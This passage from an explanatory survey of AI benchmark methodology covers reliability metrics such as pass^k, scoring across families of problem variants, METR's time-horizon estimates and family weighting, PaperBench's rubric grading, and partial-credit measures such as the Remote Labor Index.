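
Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are almost tied on a single run, but Gemini is 18 points ahead when all eight runs must succeed. By that measure, Gemini also beats GPT-6 Astra, which scores 16 points higher than Gemini on a single run. Gemini seems to have a small set of tasks that it solves nearly every time, while Kimi's successes are scattered across tasks.

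*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found a similar split on 507 business tasks with 20 runs each. Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single-run success but second on pass^20, with 46.89%. The pass^20 figures come from the simple method, so the τ-bench estimator would probably lower them.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on software work other than fixing issues, reports pass@3 scores two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the choice of metric affects which harness (the software that runs a model and gives it tools) looks better. The SimpleAgent harness beat OpenHands for five of six models on pass@3 but for only three on pass^3. The study had just 17 tasks, so the pass^3 result is close to a draw.

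Both estimators assume that the attempts are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. An agent that leaves edited files behind may make its next attempt easier or harder.

Using the wrong unit for n is a worse mistake. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when an implementation treats the unit tests of one program as separate attempts. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%. Each program is wrong and should count as one failed attempt. In simulated data with eight attempts per task, the mistake raised the average score from 4% to 97%. The paper describes the error as current practice, but a simulation can't establish how common it is. The name of the paper's corrected metric, "reliability@k",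 is confusing because the metric still measures the chance of at least one success.

### Neighbourhoods and rewordings

In *Turbulence*, Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson (2023) varied the problem instead of repeating it, while keeping its difficulty roughly constant. They wrote 60 question templates with blanks for numbers or strings. One asks for a function that adds up the even integers in a list between two positions, and each choice of positions makes a new question. They filled in every template 100 times and called each resulting set of questions a "neighbourhood". Each template has tests and a reference solution, which adjust to the chosen values.

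Honarvar and colleagues put all 6,000 questions to five models, five times each, at two settings for randomness. A template's correctness score is the share of its 500 answers that are right. They also sorted templates into four categories:

- Perfect success: every answer is right.
- Perfect failure: every answer is wrong.
- Consistent failure: some answers are right, but at least one question fails in all five rounds.
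- Random failure: some answers are wrong, but no question fails in all five rounds.

At its default setting, GPT-4 answered 82% of the questions correctly. Every family has 100 questions, so averaging by question or by family gives the same result. But 21 of the 60 families were consistent failures, so the all-variants score can't be higher than 39 of 60, or 65%.

Luck can't easily explain those 21 templates. If every answer had the same 82% chance of being right, only about one template in 60 would contain a question that failed five times in a row. CodeLlama-13B's 50 consistent failures are weaker evidence of specific gaps than GPT-4's 21, because a weaker model is more likely to fail a question five times by chance. A template on which every answer has a 50% chance of being right would contain such a question 96% of the time, even if no question in it were harder than the others.

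*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies more than 30 kinds of edit to two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The edits change the problem's description, the function's name, or the syntax and layout of partly written code, and are supposed to leave the task itself unchanged. Each kind of edit has five random versions, and a model gets credit for a problem only if it solves all five. The published scores are stricter still, because they combine all edits of the same type. A problem's description goes through ten kinds of edit, so a model has to get up to 50 versions right.

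The table shows scores for three sizes of the CodeGen-mono model before and after the edits to descriptions.

| Model size (parameters) | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, all versions | MBPP, original | MBPP, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 23.2% | 12.2% | 31.7% | 13.7% |
| 6 billion | 26.2% | 10.4% | 36.1% | 14.7% |
| 16 billion | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |

On HumanEval, the two smaller models swap places by a margin of three problems. They keep their order on MBPP, so the swap may be noise. A larger reversal does occur on MBPP when the edits change the layout of partly written code. The 2-billion-parameter model falls from 45.0% to 33.3%, while the 6-billion-parameter model falls from 53.5% to 28.9%.

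### Newer models scored both ways

In *DCP-Bench-Open* (2025), a model writes a program for a scheduling or puzzle-like problem, and the benchmark runs that same program on several sets of input data. On the 23 problems with more than one set, gpt-5.1 and a Kimi K2 model each solved 78.3% when only the default data counted, and 60.9% when the program had to work on every set. The two models stayed tied for first. Each model lost four problems because its programs gave a right answer on the default data without solving the general problem. The drop isn't due to random variation between attempts, because the same program ran on every set.

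Scoring by family can also distinguish models that score the same on the original problems. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of reworded logic problems. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original problems correctly, but GPT-5.4 stayed consistent across 86.6% of the families and GPT-5.4-mini across only 60.3%. If each of the ten versions in a family had an independent 1.1% chance of error, about 90% of families would still have no errors, so the smaller model has trouble with some rewordings. Turning on its reasoning mode raised its consistency to 85.4%.

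The gap can be tiny when the model is strong and each problem has few variants. *CombEval* (2026) gave models two equivalent wordings of each counting problem and required both answers to be right, much as some vulnerability-detection tests score matched pairs of functions. This stricter rule clearly lowered the scores of gpt-5.1 and two other models, but gpt-5.5 lost only 0.76%.

A single rewording can change the order of closely ranked models. *RealSWE* (2026) replaced the problem statements of 381 coding tasks with more realistic user requests. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score fell from 49.7% to 41.6% and MiMo V2.5 Pro's from 49.1% to 44.0%, which put MiMo ahead. However, the original gap was within the margin of error, and realistic requests may leave out useful information.

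In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) kept the requests unchanged but rewrote the code around the bug in 54 instances from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Their changes, such as renaming variables or adding code that never runs, shouldn't affect what the software does. They averaged the results over variants instead of requiring success on all of them. Success rates fell by at most 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models with one harness and the most fragile with the other, so robustness rankings may not hold in a different setup.

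### How strict a family score should be

The main argument for the all-variants score is that a model can get a high average with answers that don't generalize. A programmer who asks for a scheduling program wants it to work on next week's data, so a program that works only on the default example is a failure. GPT-4 scored 82% on *Turbulence*, even though over a third of the templates contained a question it never got right.

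But some of the drop under strict scoring comes from randomness between runs rather than from the variants. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time will solve five versions in a row only 33% of the time, even if the rewording has no effect. Mahmud and colleagues ran their agents repeatedly on the original code for this reason. The proper baseline for an all-variants score over five versions is pass^5 on the original problem. Comparing that score with the ordinary success rate exaggerates the harm done by the variants. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by having each model always choose its most likely output.

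The score also drops as families grow, which makes benchmarks hard to compare, although the drop is usually smaller than it would be if failures were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds on 69% of single runs in *FinancialAuditBench*. If every run of every task had that same chance, its pass^8 would be 5%, but it is 44% because failures concentrate in certain tasks. Failures on variants probably concentrate in certain families in the same way.

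A faulty variant may be the more serious problem. If one question in a family of 100 has a wrong test, a perfect model loses one point on the average but fails the whole family on the all-variants score. Honarvar and colleagues had two programmers try a question from every template, and as a result reworded several templates and fixed several bugs in the tests. For 90% of the rewordings sampled in *ReCode*, most annotators judged that the meaning was fully preserved. One published example changes "string", a technical term for text, to "chain". If a tenth of all rewordings were faulty, independently of each other, only 59% of families of five would have no faulty rewordings, and only about 0.5% of families of 50. The largest CodeGen-mono model kept 42% of its HumanEval score over up to 50 versions, so most of the flagged rewordings can't have made the task impossible, though they may still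 account for part of the drop.

The error rate depends on who or what writes the variants. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to generate new versions of coding problems and checked a sample by hand. It found that 95% of the versions generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet were consistent with the original, compared with 83% for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. At those rates, 60% and 16% of families of ten would have no errors. Rewriting code is safer than rewriting text because existing tests can catch mistakes. Mahmud and colleagues applied their edits to three projects with about 43,000 tests, and no test result changed.

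Even a valid variant can cause failures that have little to do with a model's ability to solve the problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that word-level changes reduced HumanEval scores to nearly zero because models copied the altered words into their code, which then wouldn't run. A user would still have a broken program, but the failure doesn't show that the model couldn't work out the solution.

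The pass^k formula offers a compromise that none of these benchmarks seems to use for variants. If a model solves c of the n variants in a family, C(c, k) / C(n, k) is the chance that it has solved all of k variants drawn at random from that family. With k fixed at 10, a model that solves 99 of 100 variants, perhaps because one is faulty, scores 90% for the family instead of zero. Fixing k also makes families of different sizes comparable. If a model has an independent 98% chance of solving each variant, its expected all-variants score is 82% for families of 10 and 13% for families of 100, but with k = 10 its expected score is 82% for both.

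*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which builds math problems from 100 templates, shows that extra variants add little precision to an average score. With 20 instances per template, 93% of the variance in a model's score came from differences between templates. Going from 10 to 20 instances per template reduced the standard error by only 3%, while halving it would take about 400 templates. If coding templates behave similarly, the 100 questions per template in *Turbulence* are useful mainly for finding the values on which a model fails.

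## METR's time horizon: weighting families of tasks

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks come in families, like the issues in SWE-bench, and METR's weights are a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally.

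### From timed tasks to a horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sets. The 97 HCAST tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from one minute to 30 hours. The seven RE-Bench tasks are machine-learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. The 66 SWAA tasks, which METR created for the paper, are single-step tasks that take 30 seconds or less.

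For most tasks, METR timed skilled people and used the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. One very slow attempt affects a geometric mean less than an ordinary mean. Researchers estimated the length of most of the remaining tasks. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored every run as a success or a failure.

METR fits a curve to each model's results:

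p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, and the fit determines h and β. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In a research note from March, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.6. On the same curve, the model has a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task.

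A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its current estimates, describes GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

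The measure also depends on what counts as one task. METR treats 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. It uses "long task" to mean a single piece of work that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem.

A time horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. On a few issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The models' success rates fit the contractors' times better, so Kwa and colleagues suggest interpreting a horizon as the time a task would take someone new to the project.

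### The square root of family size

METR groups similar tasks into families. One HCAST family asks for crossword puzzles of different sizes, such as 3×3 and 5×5. Because results within a family are correlated, METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so the whole family has a weight of √n.

The table compares this rule with the two simpler ones. Its last two columns show each rule applied to the 500 instances of SWE-bench Verified, with each repository treated as a family. Kwa and colleagues also grouped instances by repository when they used the square-root rule to estimate time horizons from that benchmark.

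| Rule | Weight of one task in a family of 16 | Weight of the whole family | Django's share of SWE-bench Verified | Flask's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task equal | 1 | 16 | 46.2% | 0.2% |
| METR's rule | 1/4 | 4 | 23.7% | 1.6% |
| Every family equal | 1/16 | 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the square root halves Django's share without giving Flask's single issue as much weight as all of Django's.

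*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calls the square-root weighting a heuristic, but the design effect suggests when it is reasonable. If the tasks in a family of 16 have a correlation of 0.2, they carry as much information as four independent tasks, and METR's rule gives the family a weight of four. For a family of four tasks, which gets a weight of two, the weight matches the information at a correlation of about 0.33. METR's rule therefore suits moderately correlated tasks, though no single correlation makes it exact for families of every size.

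The weights also affect how much tasks of different lengths count. SWAA's very short tasks made up 39% of the original tasks but only five of more than 50 families, so they would have much more influence if tasks were weighted equally than if families were. However, recent models solve nearly all the SWAA tasks, and leaving them out makes little difference to the horizons.

### How much the weights matter

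METR's March note tested the estimates against other reasonable choices. The effects below are on the 50% horizons of recent models.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizon |
|---|---|
| Drop the family weights | Less than 10% |
| Drop the SWAA tasks | Less than 10% |
| Treat every task over 8 hours as 8 hours long | 10–15% lower |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is plausible |
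| Drop the public tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Resample families, tasks and runs | 95% interval often extends a factor of two each way |

Family weights are among the least important choices in the table. A mistake that METR corrected that month had a larger effect. The fitting procedure included a penalty that made the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Kwa and colleagues also tried weights of 1/n, which count every family equally, and report that their results were largely robust to such changes.

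A time horizon of many hours can depend partly on tasks that take a few minutes. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this improved its results. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

The last row of the table is METR's confidence interval. To compute it, METR draws a random sample of families, then of tasks within each family, then of runs within each task, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. A family may appear several times in a sample or not at all. With the current suite's 79 families, any given one is missing from about 37% of samples. Because related tasks enter and leave the sample together, the estimates vary more than if each task were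 drawn separately, which makes the interval wider.

Most of this width comes from the choice of tasks rather than from chance variation between runs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which announced a revised task suite, compared two software systems for running the evaluations. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with one system (95% interval 104 to 1,285 minutes) and 270 minutes with the other.

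Extra runs of the same tasks would barely narrow that interval. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and the fitted success rates were right. After a model has been run on a task a few times, another run usually gives the same result, so narrowing the interval requires new tasks, preferably in new families.

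### The trend and the single estimate

Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of 207 days has a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In relative terms, that is much narrower than the interval for any one model's horizon. All the models attempt the same tasks, so a suite that happens to be easy for AI raises all their horizons together. If it doubled every horizon, the trend line would move up, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, would stay the same.

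*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found the same contrast when it examined the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR's correction for errors in task lengths tends to lower recent horizons, so it isn't clear whether the published figures are too high or too low.

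The direction of the trend is very secure. METR's revised estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 6.5 doublings. Even if the second figure were ten times too high, more than three doublings would remain. Nguyen and Fithian criticize the method but don't dispute the exponential growth.

A precise horizon for one model and a small lead over another both deserve much less trust. But overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are tied, because some of the error is common to both. A better test would resample the task families and compute the difference between the two models each time, much as Miller does with question-by-question differences.

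The rate of growth in time horizons is less certain than its direction. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Both trends were exponential, but the SWE-bench figure relies on annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take. Four issues that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes took METR's contractors about 33 minutes on average. Underestimating the time for easy tasks makes weaker models' horizons appear too short, and growth therefore appears too fast.

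For forecasts, an error in the rate matters far more than an error in the level. Kwa and colleagues started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 model and a doubling time of 218 days, and calculated that models would reach a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon would delay that by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

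### What changed in Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so only 102 carried over unchanged. The table gives the 50% horizons before and after, in minutes, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
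| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The new suite keeps the models in the same order but changes the ratios between their horizons. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and is 1.5 times on the new one. The later GPT-4's horizon was 57% longer than the earlier version's on the old suite, and the two are almost equal on the new one. Most new estimates lie within the old intervals, but the November GPT-4's is just below its old interval.

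Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made growth look faster. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so the horizon grew about 4.6-fold per year on the old suite and 6.9-fold on the new one. For models since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for the three oldest models instead of retesting them.

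METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to the new evaluation software. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new doubling time since 2023 is within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR acknowledges that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites overlap heavily. The change of tasks affected the growth rate more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did.

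### Too few long tasks

The estimates are weakest for the longest tasks, where few independent families support them. The revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But those 31 tasks represent at most 31 families, and METR had human timings for only five of the tasks, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

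No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and at that length Claude Opus 4.6's fitted curve still predicts a 37% success rate. The suite therefore has almost no tasks long enough to show where the model mostly fails, so the estimate relies on the curve's shape where data is missing.

A handful of tasks can determine the result. When METR dropped the 34 public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over seven, almost entirely because the RE-Bench problems were among them. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 86% to 100% of its runs on four of those problems, where Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 50% or less. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the problems, and METR checked and found no sign that the model had memorized them.

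Each RE-Bench problem appears to be its own family, so METR's rule gives it the full weight of one task. Four such problems have a combined weight of 4, almost as much as a family of 20 tasks, which has a weight of about 4.5. The rule prevents large families from dominating, but it increases the influence of small ones. At the long end, that influence comes from very few tasks, a problem that family weights can't fix.

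METR mostly accepts the criticism. In its March note, it calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, but says the wide confidence intervals already reflect it. This reply is only partly convincing, because resampling shows how much the estimate depends on the tasks METR has but can't show how models would do on kinds of long task that the suite lacks.

Nguyen and Fithian used the models' results to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. A jump in the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Difficulty could also level off or rise steeply beyond 30 hours, and METR's current tasks couldn't detect it.

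METR has also responded by building longer tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) said that most tasks in the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page of estimates and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is from November 20, 2026. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated lengths far beyond those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially,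 but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

Errors in estimated task lengths can distort the trend as well as individual horizons. METR found that about 80% of its length estimates were within a factor of four of the true value. An error that changed all the lengths by the same factor would leave the doubling time unchanged, but overestimating only the longest tasks would inflate the newest models' horizons and make growth look faster. For example, if Claude Opus 4.5's horizon were half as long as estimated, the average doubling time between the first GPT-4 and that model would be about 18% longer.

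## PaperBench and other long tasks graded in steps

METR scores each run of a long task as a success or a failure, and SWE-bench likewise gives no partial credit for an issue. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, instead gives credit for thousands of small parts. AI agents have to reproduce the experiments in machine-learning papers without using the original code. They write their own, along with a script that reruns everything on a fresh machine. A human expert needs at least several days for one paper.

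### How 20 papers become 8,316 requirements

The 20 papers come from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, the researchers worked with one of its authors to write a tree-shaped rubric. The top item is that the paper has been reproduced. The branches divide this into smaller outcomes until an expert could check each in under 15 minutes. The items at the ends of the branches, called leaves, are the 8,316 graded requirements. A language model marks each leaf pass or fail.

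Each item also has a weight for its importance relative to the other items under the same parent. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, calculated level by level up to the top of the tree. Suppose a rubric has a method branch with a weight of 3 and a results branch with a weight of 1. A submission passes three of the four equally weighted leaves under the method branch and neither of the two under the results branch. The branches score 75% and 0%, so the submission scores (3 × 75% + 1 × 0%) / 4, or about 56%, although it passed only half the leaves.

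The PaperBench score is the mean of the 20 paper scores, so it is a per-family average with each paper as a family. The rubrics range from 69 to 1,963 leaves. The largest has 24% of all the leaves but only 5% of the weight in the score.

### Substantial scores without a reproduced paper

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main 2025 experiment, at 21.0%. The human figures below are the best of three attempts on each of three papers by people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs.

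| Type of requirement | Leaves | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Humans, three papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code looks correct | 3,674 | 35.4% | 72.4% |
| The code runs as required | 4,076 | 1.8% | 20.4% |
| The results match the paper | 566 | 0.7% | 8.9% |
| **Replication score** | 8,316 | 21.0% | 41.4% |

Nearly all of Claude's score came from code that looked right to the grader. The highest score any agent got in the tables of individual results was 68%, on one paper, so no agent fully reproduced a paper. A different setup that kept models from stopping early raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 13.2% to 24.4%, but o1 still didn't fully reproduce any paper.

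*AgentTime* (2026) notes that PaperBench has no pass mark. Requiring 100% would hardly work, because the automated grader makes mistakes. It agreed with human graders on about 83% of leaves. Even if it misgraded only 1% of them, independently of each other, a perfect reproduction would pass every leaf only half the time on the smallest rubric and 1.5% of the time on one of average size. The 0.7% for matching results is therefore much better evidence that these agents were far from reproducing a paper than the absence of perfect scores is.

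### The latest scores

The highest recent score on the full benchmark appears to be 33.7%, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* for their system, AiScientist, using the GLM-5 model. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 29.5% in the same study, and no system scored above 65% on any paper. In November, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) reported 29.9% for a cheaper system in *CLEAR*.

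In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published a table with much higher numbers under the name PaperBench, including 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max and 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, these scores are for Code-Dev, a version that grades only the code-writing leaves and doesn't run the code. Code-Dev leaves out 56% of the requirements, including every one that checks a result. The rise from 34% to 93% is therefore weak evidence of progress, especially since the models and graders also differ. The newer models might score much higher than 34% on the full benchmark, but the table doesn't include that test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex uses another denominator, a subset of ten papers with smaller data files.

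The last column below is a rough recount based on Chen and colleagues' results for each paper. It weights each paper by its number of leaves but keeps the rubric's weights within the paper.

| System | Every paper equal | Papers weighted by leaves |
|---|---|---|
| AiScientist with GLM-5 | 33.7% | 39.5% |
| AiScientist with Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 29.5% | 30.1% |

The ranking stays the same, but the top system's lead over Codex grows from 4.3 points to 9.3. The paper with 1,963 leaves accounts for nearly half of the 9.3-point lead.

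Starace and colleagues acknowledge that 20 papers is a small sample, but reply that the benchmark tests thousands of individual requirements. This reply is weak because requirements from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together. The variation between papers gives Codex's score a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with about 0.5 if all 8,316 requirements were independent. Together they carry roughly as much information as 150 independent requirements. When scores are compared paper by paper, AiScientist's 4.3-point lead is just under two standard errors.

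### The arithmetic of splitting

Dividing a task into parts raises the score even if the model and the work stay the same. Suppose a model's chance of success halves with every four hours of work, measured by how long a person would need. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is

p = (1/2)^(t/4)

The model finishes an eight-hour task 25% of the time. If an evaluator splits the task into eight one-hour parts and starts the model fresh on each, with the earlier parts already done correctly, the model finishes each part 84% of the time.

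| Parts | Length of each | Average share of parts finished | Chance of finishing every part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 71% | 25% |
| 8 | 1 hour | 84% | 25% |
| 32 | 15 minutes | 96% | 25% |

The last column never changes because the chances multiply: eight successes in a row at 84% each have a probability of 25%.

Grading one continuous run by steps gives a score between 25% and 84%. If the first failure ends the run, the model completes an average of 0.84 + 0.84² + … + 0.84⁸ ≈ 4 of the eight hourly steps, or about 50%. A developer could therefore accurately report 25%, 50% or 84% for the same model on the same work.

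### Whether the failure rate is constant

These numbers are based on the assumption that the model is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work, however far it has got. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this assumption fit METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. A constant rate would make sense if a long task were a chain of steps that all had to succeed, and if agents rarely recovered from mistakes. Ord called the evidence suggestive and had not formally compared the two curves. People's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate would predict.

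Newer data fit the assumption of a constant failure rate less well. Under that assumption, a model's 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The ratio was about 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is fairly close, but METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 give only 0.10. If a model had a 50% horizon of four hours and a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, it would finish 40% of eight-hour tasks and 70% of one-hour tasks. Splitting the eight-hour tasks into one-hour steps would still raise its score, but by less than in the example above.

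Ord has since changed position, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's 2026 conclusion that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. But Zhao shows that success rates by task length can't establish this either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If a model's chance of success halved every hour on half of the tasks and every 16 hours on the rest, its average success rate would be 73% on one-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 73% at one hour would give only 8% at eight, so the failure rate would seem to decline with time even though it was constant within every task.

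Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In all four experiments, which used two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same first steps. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real work. If real work shows a drop of any size, multiplying the scores from separately tested parts will overstate a model's chance of finishing the whole job.

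### The Remote Labor Index: whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) counts entire freelance projects, 240 in all, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9. An AI agent gets credit for a project only if human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

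In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects, or about six. In November 2026 Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The unit is still a whole project, so splitting projects into smaller parts can't explain the increase. Agents have become far better at completing these projects, though even the best one still fails on most of them.

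Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics in preliminary tests but dropped them because an agent's work could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. To measure partial progress, they asked evaluators which of two agents' attempts was closer to an acceptable result and converted the answers into Elo ratings. They also added up the prices of the completed projects.

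| Agent | Projects completed | Elo (human work = 1,000) | Share of total project value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 436 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 | 0.1% |

Counting dollars instead of projects cuts every agent's result by more than half, because the projects they completed were cheaper than average. Manus ranks first by every measure. The order of the other agents changes, but each completed only two to five projects, so the differences between them in the project and dollar columns mean little.

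### Partial credit beside full completions

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark with tasks in fields such as engineering, health and law, gives partial credit for each task but counts a task as fully passed only if it gets a perfect score. Qwen's August table lists both the partial-credit score and the full-pass rate for four models. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming both cover the same tasks.

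| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average score | Average score on the unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 53.6% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 27.0% | 52.4% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.0% | 45.1% | 25% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.8% | 31.1% | 22% |

Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Opus 4.8 completed the same share of tasks, so a customer who needs finished work has no reason to prefer either based on these results. Qwen3.8-Max got further on the tasks it didn't finish, so someone who plans to complete the work by hand might prefer it.

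Partial credit can be counted in more than one unit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated network exercise with 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. A run that reaches five milestones scores 56% by milestones but may score a different percentage by steps, and it hasn't achieved the final objective.

Partial credit is most useful when models rarely or never complete a whole task. The models in the main 2025 PaperBench experiment scored from 2.6% to 21.0%, but all would have scored zero if only fully reproduced papers had counted. Partial credit also helps diagnose failures. Scores by requirement type showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write plausible code but seldom got it to run as required. *APEX-Agents* (2026) ranks agents by the share of tasks on which they meet every criterion, since all the criteria are essential, but recommends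 the average share of criteria met as a potentially better training signal.

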